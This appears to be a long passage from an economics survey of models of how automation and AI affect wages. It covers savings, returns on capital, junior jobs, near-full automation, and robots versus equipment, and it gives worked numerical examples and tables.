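In this example, automation is "so-so" and lowers the wage at first unless the machines do the work for about a sixth or less of what the workers cost. If people take up new tasks worth 3 percent of production while machines take over old ones, the labor share stays at 60 percent and the wage does not fall.

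The long-run gain to workers is so small that it disappears if the yearly cost of a machine settles just 0.75 percent above its old level. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) puts that cost at 11.5 percent of the machine's price, made up of a 6.5 percent return and 5 percent for wear. A rise in the return from 6.5 to about 6.6 percent would therefore be enough to eliminate the gain.

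### Savers who earn less

In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) describe an economy in which the people who lose from automation are also the ones who save. Everyone lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work, spend half their pay and save the rest by investing in machines and their own education. When they are old, they live on the income from their machines and skills. Machines can replace the young but need skilled people to run them.

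In their example, output is 10 × N^0.6 × S^0.4, where S is skill and N is the combined work of the young and the machines. (Their text gives an exponent of 0.5, but their figures follow from 0.6.) Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as productive.

| | Before | When machines improve | One generation later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
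| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skill | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |

Output almost triples at first, and the old, who own the machines and the skills, collect the gain. The young earn half as much as before and therefore save half as much, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and less skill. Output ends up only 25 percent above its old level.

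Whether the later generations are worse off depends on how much they value consumption in youth relative to old age. They consume less when young, 1.0 instead of 2.6, but more when old, 20.6 instead of 13.0, because each unit they save earns four times as much as before. Sachs and Kotlikoff weight the two periods equally, and their measure of lifetime well-being falls from 5.76 to 4.58. With the same consumption figures, people who cared more than twice as much about old age as about youth would gain.

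Saving also matters less in the example than in the argument. People invest in machines and education until both pay the same return, and this alone fixes the wage of the young at 2.03, however much they save. Lower saving reduces output and skill, but the wage falls because machines can do everything an unskilled person can. This is closer to full automation of unskilled work than to the task example, in which people keep 95 percent of their tasks. If machines were poorer substitutes, the wage might not fall at all. In the general version of the model, better machines lower unskilled pay at first only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled labor is high enough, which means above 2.5 with the example's other numbers.

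A tax can make every generation better off than it was before the invention. When the old receive their windfall, the government takes about a fifth of the machines, keeps them running and pays the income to the young. The young still earn a wage of 2.03, but they also receive about 5 from the machines, and the measure of well-being rises to 16.4. Even the old who pay the tax end up at 10.48, well above the 5.76 of the generation before them.

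Kotlikoff and Sachs developed the idea with Benzell and LaGarda in *Robots Are Us* (2015). In their model, firms produce with capital and computer code. Code written earlier competes with people who write code now, and under some conditions everyone is worse off in the long run. They warn that crude remedies, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting the supply of labor, can make matters worse. In *Robots* (2015), Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda found that harm is more likely when people save little. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots hurt later generations while large ones help them.

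The weakest point in this line of argument is its assumption that the owners of machines are old and consume everything they have. In Allen's account of industrial Britain, by contrast, a shift of income from workers to owners made capital grow faster. If the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, automation could raise saving today as well.

Sachs and Kotlikoff point to American incomes by age. In 1950, the median income of men aged 45 to 54 was 4 percent higher than that of men aged 25 to 34. The gap grew to 11 percent in 1970 and 41 percent in 2011. Among women, it narrowed slightly after 1970. The figures for men fit the model, but they would also fit other explanations, including competition from low-paid workers abroad, which Sachs and Kotlikoff accept as a partial explanation.

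### A higher price for capital

Moll and colleagues let people save at any age and still find that automation can permanently lower the average wage. They start from the fact that fortunes do not last, because owners die without leaving anything, heirs spend the money, or businesses fail. People who have lost their wealth must rebuild it from their wages, so the economy can keep a larger stock of capital relative to wages only if saving earns a higher return.

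In the simplest version of their model, the long-run return on wealth is

r = ρ + p × σ × a,

where ρ measures how impatient people are, p is the yearly chance of losing one's wealth, σ measures how reluctant people are to postpone consumption, and a is capital's share of income after wear. If fortunes lasted forever, p would be zero and the return would always equal ρ, which is the constant interest rate of the earlier proofs. With their values, 4.5 percent for p and 2 for σ, an increase of ten points in capital's share raises the return by 0.9 points.

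To estimate the size of the effect, they assumed that automation caused the entire fall in the American labor share between 1980 and 2014, when capital's share rose from 34.5 to 43 percent. They also assumed that the automated work had cost 30 percent more when people did it, which makes the productivity gain only about 2.5 percent. In their model, the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. The average wage is 3 percent lower by 2020 than it would have been without automation, and 1 percent lower in the long run. If the interest rate had stayed constant, the average wage would have ended higher than without automation.

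The supply of capital in this model is quite responsive, eventually growing by about 50 percent when the return rises by one percentage point. With the same responsiveness, the return in the example with the 60 percent labor share would rise by about 0.2 points, and the wage would end roughly 0.7 percent lower instead of 0.5 percent higher.

In a richer version of the model, with risky investments and different kinds of workers, the average wage barely changes, but wages fall for most workers below the 80th percentile. They fall by 10 percent at the 25th percentile, where many people did routine work, and rise by 7 percent at the 95th. Total income rises by 55 percent for the richest 0.1 percent of households, who own much of the capital.

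The model's central prediction, a higher return on capital, seems to clash with the long fall in interest rates. The return on safe US assets fell by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020. Moll and colleagues reply that the return on business capital matters more, and it rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020. But that measure counts all income left after wages and taxes, including any profits from market power. They acknowledge that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would raise returns and the incomes of the rich in the same way, so the rise does not show that automation was the cause. They also concede that their model leaves out the fact that the rich save at a higher rate, which would hold the return down.

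If scarce capital delays the recovery of wages, workers have a reason to want faster investment even when they own no capital. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2023), in *Growth, Income Distribution and Policy Implications of Automation*, modeled an economy in which workers are the majority and vote on taxes and on a payment to every worker. During the transition they vote for lower taxes on capital, because faster investment raises their wages. In the long run they vote for higher taxes on capital. Most of the benefit of voting goes to the owners. Compared with fixed taxes, voting raises the owners' gain from automation from 57.7 to 84.5 percent of consumption and the workers' gain from 24.6 to 26.1 percent.

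### Capital that brings more automation

In the cases discussed so far, more capital has always helped workers. Acemoglu describes economies in which it hurts them, because abundant capital makes it profitable to develop machines for more tasks. In one example, output per worker is (1 − θ) × k^θ, where k is capital per worker and θ is the extent of automation, which also equals capital's share of income. The company that develops the technology picks the θ that maximizes output, which rises with k.

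| Capital per worker | Extent of automation | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20% | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 4.5 | 33% | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 7.4 | 50% | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 20.1 | 67% | 2.46 | 0.82 |

When capital per worker roughly doubles, from 3.5 to 7.4, the wage falls by 17 percent from 0.82, although output rises by a third. If the extent of automation had stayed at 20 percent, the same capital would have raised the wage to 0.95. Beyond 7.4 the wage starts to rise again, because people have few tasks left to lose and each further step adds a lot to output. Capital must grow to nearly six times its starting level before the wage returns to 0.82.

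The result depends on one company developing the technology while other firms decide how many people to hire. If each firm chose both its technology and its workforce, without affecting other firms, more capital could not lower wages. Acemoglu considers this separation realistic because most firms buy their technology from someone else.

A harder objection is that capital and wages grew together for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu answers with a growth model in which companies also develop technology that makes workers more productive. Wages rise in the long run in this model, but a higher saving rate leads companies to automate more and develop less of this technology, so wages first drop below their previous path and then grow more slowly. Wage growth alone therefore cannot refute the mechanism. Evidence on whether firms automate more when capital becomes cheaper could test it,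 but Acemoglu leaves that to future research.

If Moll and his co-authors are right, policies that encourage saving would help wages recover, but in Acemoglu's examples they can delay the recovery.

### Junior jobs and the supply of experience

Experience is also a kind of capital, and people acquire it by working. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that machines that do beginners' work can lower long-run output, even with perfect labor and credit markets. In the model, some careers begin with a junior job that teaches the skills for a senior one. Other jobs need no experience and pay the same at every age.

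Suppose a worker earns $20,000 a year as a junior and $40,000 as a senior twenty years later. A machine then does junior work for 10 percent less. Juniors have to accept $18,000, or firms will use the machine. Seniors become more valuable because the junior work that supports them is cheaper, and by the model's formula their pay rises to about $42,200. Average pay over the career rises slightly, from $30,000 to $30,100. But the raise comes twenty years after the cut, so at 4 percent interest the career is worth almost 3 percent less to someone choosing it at twenty.

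Some young people therefore take jobs that need no experience. The career had paid them more over a lifetime to compensate for the wait, so each person who leaves it produces less on average. In this model workers receive all output after the cost of the machines, so lower output means lower average earnings. Output rises at first, while the economy still has all its experienced workers, who now earn more. It falls below its old level when that generation retires.

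The loss occurs only if the machines save little, because large savings raise output by more than the lost experience lowers it. Long-term contracts cannot prevent the loss, since young people already borrow freely against their future pay. A policy that kept junior jobs attractive would hurt workers who are already senior when the machines arrive. The tax in Sachs and Kotlikoff also leaves the old with less than they would have without it, though everyone is better off than before the invention.

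Asriyan and colleagues used the model to estimate the effect of industrial robots in the United States. They estimated that robots could do 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior tasks. If robots cut the cost of a task by 30 percent, total output, including work at home, rises by 2.6 percent. Without the loss of experienced workers, it would rise by about 3.5 percent. The output of the market economy rises by only about half a percent, because 4.5 percent of people leave the labor force.

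That last figure is suspiciously large. The share of American men aged 20 to 59 outside the labor force rose from 10.4 percent in 1980 to 15.0 percent in 2019. Robots alone would therefore explain nearly all of the increase, although Asriyan and his co-authors accept that other forces contributed. The calculation also assumes a real interest rate of 10 percent, based on the cost of personal loans. At that rate, a dollar of senior pay received in twenty years is worth 15 cents today, compared with 46 cents at 4 percent. A lower rate would make young people less sensitive to the delay and shrink the estimated effect.

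### What past automation did to American wages

Automation's effect on wages is easiest to measure for robots, because they replace people in identifiable tasks and some places adopted far more of them than others. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labor markets in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered American wages by about 0.4 percent. They observed differences between places, so the national figure depends on assumptions about how much the rest of the country gained from cheaper goods.

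Asriyan and colleagues compared industries and found the pattern their theory predicts. Between 1980 and the 2010s, with total exposure to robots held constant, employment fell about 10 percent further in an industry where robots were more biased toward junior tasks by one standard deviation, a typical difference between industries. The workforce in such industries also grew older, and pay rose faster from one year to the next for workers who stayed, which suggests a steeper career ladder. People who left one industry may have found work in another, so the comparison cannot show that average pay in the country fell. The study also covers robots in factories, so it does not settle whether AI has reduced entry-level office jobs since 2023.

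Economists have to use a model to estimate how automation as a whole affects the average wage. Moll and colleagues estimate a loss of 1 to 3 percent, holding everything else at its 1980 level. American wages rose over the period, so automation at most slowed their growth. The estimated loss would be smaller if market power or other forces caused part of the fall in the labor share. The model fits the pattern across the income distribution better. Tax records show that between 1980 and 2012, incomes in the lower half stagnated or fell, mostly because pay stagnated, while incomes at the top 0.1 percent threshold grew by about 5 percent a year.

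By the same calculation, automation accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in US total factor productivity between 1980 and 2014. When machines cut costs this little, workers gain only a small amount even if capital is plentiful, and a slightly higher return on capital is enough to turn that gain into a loss.

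## Nearly complete automation and the pace of investment, 2024–2026

Industrial robots and office software took over only a small part of American work between 1980 and 2014. AI may take over most of it. Korinek and Suh built their 2024 model to study how wages change as the share of work that machines can do approaches 100 percent. In the model, wages can collapse well before machines can do everything, and they recover only if investment catches up and some tasks remain for people.

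### Scarce labor and replaceable labor

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they measure by how much computation a machine needs. This ranking doesn't match what people find difficult. Multiplying two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over uneven ground takes many. As computing power grows, machines can do every task up to a higher point in the ranking, and only people can do the tasks above it.

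Acemoglu and Restrepo credit new kinds of work with sustaining the demand for labor, but in this model new work gives workers no lasting protection. A new job such as writing prompts for AI combines small tasks that already existed, like defining a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. Once machines can do these tasks, they can do the new job too.

In a task below the frontier, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and labor and productivity both equal 1, output is

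Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²),

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is capital. The wage is Y² × (1 − a)². The next table sets capital at 10, so the machines could do ten times as much work as the whole workforce.

| Automated share | Labor in each human task | Capital in each automated task | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
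| 50% | 2 | 20 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 14.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 5 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 10 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 10/11 (91%) | 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, the tasks people still do limit output. When machines take over half the tasks, people can do twice as much of the rest, and the wage more than triples. Beyond about 70 percent automation, people crowd into so few tasks that an extra worker adds less and less. Between 80 and 91 percent, output rises by 14 percent and the wage falls by 73 percent. When 10/11 of tasks (about 91 percent) are automated, each human task contains as much labor as each automated task contains capital, so an extra person adds no more to output than an extra machine. If automation goes further, some people work alongside machines in automated tasks, and the wage stays at 1.0.

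The point at which labor stops being scarce depends only on capital per worker, but the elasticity affects how high the wage climbs before then. With an elasticity of 2, the wage in the example would peak at about 2.2, when machines can do about a third of the tasks. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also use an elasticity of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They trace the value to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The height of the peak is therefore uncertain, but the final wage is 1.0 for any elasticity.

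That final wage equals the wage without machines, because the example assumes that machines and people are equally productive in every automated task. If technology made both more productive, the wage would rise in proportion.

### How fast capital has to grow

At 90 percent automation, the wage is 1.2 with 10 units of capital and 30.5 with 100. Once machines can do every task, the wage is 1.0 no matter how much capital there is.

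Caselli and Manning prove that better technology raises wages when the interest rate is constant, and their result holds in this model until machines take over the last task. If using a unit of capital always costs 0.25 a year, the wage is ((1 − 0.5a)/(1 − a))² as long as a is below 1.

| Automated share | Capital that firms use | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 99 | 30.25 |
| 99% | 9,999 | 2,550 |
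| 100% | unlimited | 1 |

In the third row, an enormous economy depends on people for the last 1 percent of its tasks, so their work is extremely valuable. When machines can do those tasks too, the wage drops from 2,550 to 1. However, firms would need a hundred times as much capital to go from 90 to 99 percent automation at the old interest rate, and no real economy could save that much quickly. Korinek and Suh prove that the wage lies between its level when the interest rate stays constant and its level with no new capital.

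Keeping the wage from falling takes less capital. In the example with 10 units of capital, the wage is 3.7 when machines can do 80 percent of tasks. To keep it there, capital must grow to about 19 when machines can do 90 percent of tasks and about 192 when they can do 99 percent. Holding the wage steady while automating one more percentage point of tasks requires new investment, beyond replacing worn-out machines, equal to about 4.5 percent of a year's output at 80 percent automation and 10 percent at 90 percent.

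When few human tasks are left, wages collapse unless capital grows about as fast as those tasks disappear. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages eventually grow by 2 percent a year. Wages grow fastest, by 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent a year, and above 18 percent they fall to the floor and stay there.

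Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labor share shrinks toward zero. (The paper gives the limit as one, but the growth rates it derives imply zero.)

The speed limit of 18 percent depends on very high saving. Households in the model save 56 percent of their income in the long run. If they saved 30 percent, capital could grow by only about 5 percent a year, and automation faster than that would push wages to the floor. If they saved 20 percent, which is closer to what rich countries save today, capital would eventually stop growing and wages would reach the floor at any steady pace of automation, though at 1 percent a year this would take centuries. Technology that made capital more productive would raise the limit.

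### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, each starting with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and a labor share of 66 percent. With their parameter values, the wage starts at about 1.40 and the floor is 0.5, so a fall to the floor cuts workers' pay by almost two thirds.

In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and total wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years or after 5, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years, when machines can do about 84 percent of tasks. Output then grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay at the floor.

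In the fourth scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years, but machines take over the remaining tasks only slowly. Wages collapse, as in the 5-year scenario, and start rising again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The length of the slump depends on saving. Suppose machines suddenly become able to do 95 percent of tasks. Labor becomes scarce again once capital has grown from 4.6 to 19. With the other values unchanged, this takes about 7 years if 56 percent of income is saved, 21 years at 30 percent and 144 years at 20 percent. During the slump capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, so its owners would have a strong reason to save. But the model has only one household, which owns all the capital and does all the work, so it cannot show how people who live on wages would get by until the recovery.

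The recovery also depends on tasks that machines never take over. Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so the complexity of human work probably has an upper limit. If so, people would permanently keep only the tasks that law or custom reserves for them, possibly including those of judges and priests. Even an endless supply of human tasks would not keep wages above the return on capital if production also depended on a fixed factor such as a mineral.

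A government could also slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start holding automation back in year 14. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, and at first the economy would lose little output. Eventually it would lose almost all the output that full automation would have made possible. By then, workers could gain more from a share of the larger output than from slower automation.

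The simulations assume that owners can move capital freely between tasks, although a data center, for example, cannot be converted into a tractor. Korinek and Suh therefore also consider a breakthrough that makes many tasks automatable at once but requires new computing hardware. People keep doing the work at first because none of that hardware exists yet. As companies add it, the wage falls until machines have replaced everyone in those tasks, and further investment then raises the wage. Wages would therefore fall as companies built data centers, rather than at the time of the breakthrough.

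The basic model also treats all workers as identical. If workers instead differ in the most complex task they can do, machines overtake the least skilled workers first, and those workers' pay drops to the floor. Meanwhile, the wages of a shrinking group at the top may rise without limit.

### Would a little more automation still raise wages?

Autor and Kausik estimate that if automation lowered the US labor share by 1 percent, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, while capital per hour of work stayed the same, the average wage would rise by 2.4 percent. For this to happen, output per hour would have to rise by about 3.4 percent.

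Korinek and Suh's values imply the opposite. With their starting capital held fixed, the wage peaks when machines can do 58 percent of tasks, and the simulations start past that point, at 61 percent. A 1 percent fall in the labor share would therefore lower the wage by about 0.2 percent. Both papers assume competition and constant returns and set the elasticity below 1, at 0.92 for the United States in one and 0.5 in the other.

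A more important difference is how they measure capital. Korinek and Suh measure it by the number of workers it could replace, and choose the starting amount to match the labor share. Autor and Kausik measure it in dollars per hour of work, and their formula in effect treats one dollar of capital as the counterpart of one hour of labor. In the simplest version, with an elasticity of 1, the wage is proportional to

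λ × k^(1 − λ),

where λ is the labor share and k is capital per hour. If k is 150 dollars, a fall in the labor share from 60 to 50 percent raises the wage by 38 percent. If k is 0.15 thousand dollars, which is the same amount of capital, the same fall lowers the wage by 31 percent. The dollar value of a machine does not reveal how many people it can replace, so the estimate of 2.4 percent is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

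Even if dollars were the right unit, the same formula with k at 150 dollars gives a wage that peaks at a labor share of 20 percent and falls with further automation.

The historical estimate has another weakness. Autor and Kausik separate the effect of the falling labor share from that of productivity growth. But statisticians usually count any rise in output that extra capital and hours do not explain as productivity growth. If automation raised output from the same capital and hours, the productivity figures would already include that gain, and it is unclear how much of it to attribute to the falling labor share. The American data also end in 2019, before generative AI spread.

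### When machines improve with data

Korinek and Suh assume that a machine either cannot do a task or does it as well as a person. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) let machines improve gradually. Whenever a person or a machine performs a task, the work produces data that make machines better at it, though each addition of data helps less than the last. In one example, doubling the data for a task makes machines about 15 percent more productive at it. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

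In the main version of the model, machines end up doing almost everything and the labor share shrinks toward zero, while wages rise at first and then level off. Suppose a machine can earn 100 a year in tasks that firms have already automated, so renting one costs 100 a year. If it could also do the work of 50 people in the next task, no employer would pay a person more than 2 a year for that work. If data then make machines ten times as productive in every task, the rent rises to 1,000, but one machine now does the work of 500 people, so the most an employer would pay a person is still 2.

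Wages level off if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at most 1 divided by the strength of the returns to data. In the example, that strength is 0.2, so the cutoff is 5, far above the usual estimates of the elasticity. Above the cutoff, wages can grow forever if tasks differ enough in how much machines gain from their data. Capital then concentrates in a few tasks with plenty of data, and people keep doing the rest.

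Complementary tasks therefore hurt workers in the long run, although they protect workers in the early stages of Korinek and Suh's model. When the economy cannot do without the tasks that people perform, people perform a lot of them, and this work produces the data that machines need to replace people. Data from one task may also improve machines at other tasks, as when an AI model trained on writing emails gets better at advertising copy. If such links connect all tasks, even indirectly, machines eventually take over nearly all of them at any elasticity.

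With a fixed amount of capital, the last stages of automation take very long. In the example with returns of 0.2, halving the share of tasks done by people eventually takes fifteen times as long as the whole process up to that point. This slowdown disappears if people also save and invest. More capital produces more data, and more data make capital more productive, so growth accelerates until output becomes infinite within a finite time, though wages still level off. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the result shows how strongly data and capital reinforce each other in the model.

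The two models therefore differ on whether saving protects workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines cannot do the tasks above the frontier at any price, so additional capital makes workers scarcer relative to capital and raises their pay. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines could do any task at some cost, so additional capital makes machines cheaper and moves more tasks to them, much as in Acemoglu's examples. Whether investment protects workers depends on whether people still do a task because no machine can do it or because machines are too expensive.

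Farboodi and colleagues make several assumptions that speed up automation. They assume that data never lose their value, although customers' needs change, and that all firms share data for free, although real companies guard theirs. They also assume that a machine's productivity is inversely related to its error rate, which they call a substantial assumption, and that productivity can grow without limit.

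The set of tasks is also fixed. If new tasks kept appearing, people would have an advantage in them at first, because there would be little data to train machines. The more machines could learn from data on similar older tasks, the sooner that advantage would end. If new tasks appeared slowly, that data might be enough to automate them almost at once.

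## Wages when machines can do all work, 2001–2025

In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage drops to a fixed floor when machines can do the last human task. In other models of the same situation, the floor is far below the old wage, keeps sinking, or is above the old wage. The models differ mainly because capital includes the tools people work with as well as the machines that replace them.

### Machines that keep getting cheaper

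In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (2001) tried to explain in one model why machines had raised wages so far and why they might later lower them. In his model, computers can either help people work or replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody uses them to replace people, and wages rise with output per person. Once a machine worker costs no more than a human one, employers will not pay a person more than the machine costs.

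The cost of using a machine that can replace a worker keeps falling, and the wage falls with it. Suppose such a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years. The owner must earn about $5,000 a year to cover interest and $35,000 to cover the machine's loss of value, so the wage is about $40,000. Two years later the machine costs $50,000 and the wage is about $20,000, and ten years after the start the wage is about $1,250.

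Meanwhile, with values that Hanson considered conservative, output growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, so each worker, human or machine, produces less and less. Hanson thought wages might fall below what people need to live on, though people could still grow richer if they kept a constant share of the capital.

In a more detailed version, computers take over jobs one at a time, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Wages then keep rising only if people's advantage in the remaining jobs grows without limit. If people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

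In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices because he holds the interest rate constant. To keep it constant while machines get ever cheaper, he also has to assume decreasing returns to all inputs together.

### Robots or equipment

Trammell's 2025 essay, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, shows that the wage can fall under constant returns too. In one of his models, owners can use capital as robots, which do everything a person can, or as equipment, which people and robots both need. For example, suppose output is E^(1/3) × N^(2/3), where E is equipment and N is the total number of people and robots.

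Before robots exist, each person has 100 units of equipment, the wage is 3.09, and capital earns 1.5 percent a year, ignoring wear. Robots then become available for 10 units of capital each. A robot earns the same wage as a person, so at first it returns 31 percent a year. Owners convert equipment into robots until both earn the same return, which happens when each worker, human or robot, has 5 units of equipment.

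| | No robots | Robot costs 10 | Robot costs 10, more capital | Robot costs 1,000, more capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per person | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Robots per person | 0 | 6.3 | 66.3 | 3 |
| Equipment per worker | 100 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Output per person | 4.6 | 12.5 | 115 | 31.7 |
| Wage | 3.09 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 5.29 |
| Return on capital | 1.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Labor share | 67% | 9% | 1% | 17% |

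The wage stays at 1.14 however much capital grows, because owners spend part of every new investment on robots and part on equipment for them. Trammell compares robots to extra people. If a country's population and capital both double, the wage doesn't change. The wage depends on how much equipment there is per worker, human or robot, and cheap robots reduce that amount.

Expensive robots have the opposite effect. If each robot costs 1,000 units, nobody builds one until each person has 500 units of equipment, and by then the wage has risen to 5.29. The wage then stays at 5.29 because part of any further capital goes into robots. In this example, owners build robots at once and the wage falls if a robot costs less than 200 units, while at a higher cost the wage can rise until robots are worth building.

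The proofs of Simon and of Caselli and Manning do not rule out a permanent fall in wages here because they assume that saving continues until capital earns its old return. With cheap robots, capital earns 11.4 percent whether each person has 100 units or 1,000, so no amount of saving brings the return back to 1.5 percent. Hoon reached the same result in a model where firms can turn any machine into a robot. The wage drops when robots arrive and stays down, while the return on capital rises permanently and the labor share shrinks toward zero.

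Even with expensive robots, capital would reach 500 units per person, and the wage 5.29, only if savers accepted a return of 0.5 percent a year. If they insisted on 1.5 percent, capital would stay at 100 units and the wage at 3.09. The wage could still reach 5.29 at that higher return if general progress made every kind of capital, robots included, about three times as productive.

People who own capital may gain even when the wage falls. With cheap robots, someone who owns 20 units of capital, a fifth of the average, ends up with about the same income as before. According to a figure cited by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the poorest half of the population owns little more than 5 percent of all wealth, or about 10 units each in this economy. Their average income would fall 30 percent, from 3.25 to 2.28, while average income overall would almost triple.

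The example assumes that owners can turn equipment into robots and back at once. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI capital grows while the stock of ordinary capital stays the same. Each addition lowers both the wage and the return on AI capital, because more workers, human and AI, share the same tools. Owners who could choose would eventually buy tools instead, which is why the wage in the example stops falling at 1.14. Hoon argues that investment in buildings and other structures, which takes time, would raise the wage again.

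Robots could also multiply a person's work instead of adding to it. Hoon's examples are software that searches huge databases on behalf of medical staff and machines that help older workers carry heavy loads. Each person becomes more productive as these robots accumulate, so the wage grows steadily even without other technical progress. But these robots produce nothing without a person, so an economy with only this kind is not fully automated.

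### Capital that works alone

In another of Trammell's models, owners can invest capital either in tools for people or in production that needs no people, such as a fully automated factory. The factory doesn't directly replace any workers, but it draws capital away from their tools.

Suppose each person with T units of tools produces √T, and the wage is half of that. Each unit of capital working alone produces A. Owners move capital out of tools until the last unit of tools also adds A, which leaves each person with 1/(4A²) units of tools and a wage of 1/(4A). The next table assumes 100 units of capital per person.

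| Productivity of capital working alone (A) | Tools per person | Output per person | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 100 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 100.3 | 0.25 |

With ten times as much capital, the wages in the last three rows would be the same, because all the extra capital would go to the factories. Here the wage falls toward zero as capital working alone improves, even though people and their tools still complement each other.

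More or better capital can lower wages when capital has several uses and technology mainly improves the ones that need no people. Trammell thinks economists are especially likely to overlook this case because they tend to reason that, under constant returns, more or better capital cannot lower wages if it complements labor even a little. That is true when there is only one kind of capital.

Better technology for people's own work can offset the fall. If it makes each person B times as productive, the wage in the example is B/(4A), which holds steady only if people's technology improves as fast as the factories'. Trammell writes that equal progress would raise wages, but by his own formula this requires tools to matter less than in the example, with an exponent below 1/2. With an exponent of 1/3, people's technology would have to improve only half as fast as the factories' to keep the wage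 from falling.

### How low Korinek and Suh's floor lies

In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage floor is 0.5, almost two thirds below the starting wage. The floor is what a person would produce with no capital, because machines in the model never serve as tools. In Trammell's robot model, people keep some equipment, and the wage floor depends on how much capital a robot takes.

Trammell also calls the calculation behind their number misguided. As he describes it, they fit a formula to today's economy and then make capital a perfect substitute for labor while holding one of the formula's parameters fixed. He argues that they could just as well have held a different combination of parameters fixed and gotten an arbitrarily different wage. He says Korinek confirmed to him that the choice had no particular justification.

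If capital and labor become perfect substitutes and the weights stay the same, the calculated wage depends on the units used to measure capital. Suppose output today is 1/(⅓/K + ⅔/L). After the change, output is ⅓K + ⅔L and the wage is 0.67. Measuring capital in units half as large doubles K without changing anything real. The formula for today's output becomes 0.75/(½/K + ½/L), and switching to perfect substitutes with these weights gives a wage of 0.375.

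In the March 2024 version of the paper, the share of automated tasks rises to 100 percent and the elasticity of substitution between tasks stays at 0.5, so Trammell's description does not quite fit. The wage level still depends on a similar choice, because Korinek and Suh assume that people and machines are equally productive in every automated task. Their model is therefore better evidence that wages can collapse near full automation than that they would fall by almost two thirds.

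### What it costs to compute a person's work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do any kind of work with enough compute, meaning computing power together with the energy and machines it controls. He also assumes that compute grows without limit. He uses "bottleneck work" for work that growth requires, such as producing energy or advancing science, and "supplementary work" for everything else, such as crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

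Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A person's pay then equals the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Suppose half the people in a country can do only bookkeeping and the other half only care, and output is the square root of the product of bookkeeping hours and care hours. Before AGI, everyone earns 0.50 units of output an hour. Once machines can do both jobs, an hour of bookkeeping takes 1 unit of compute and an hour of care takes 4. A unit of compute split evenly between the two jobs produces 0.25 units of output, so a bookkeeper's hourly pay falls to 0.25 and a carer's rises to 1.00.

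| | Compute per hour of bookkeeping | Compute per hour of care | Bookkeeper's wage | Carer's wage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With AGI | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Both jobs take half the compute | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Care becomes as easy as bookkeeping | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Better algorithms don't lower wages if they improve all work equally. Each job then takes less compute, but each unit of compute produces more, and the two effects cancel out. A carer's wage falls only when machines improve at care faster than at other work.

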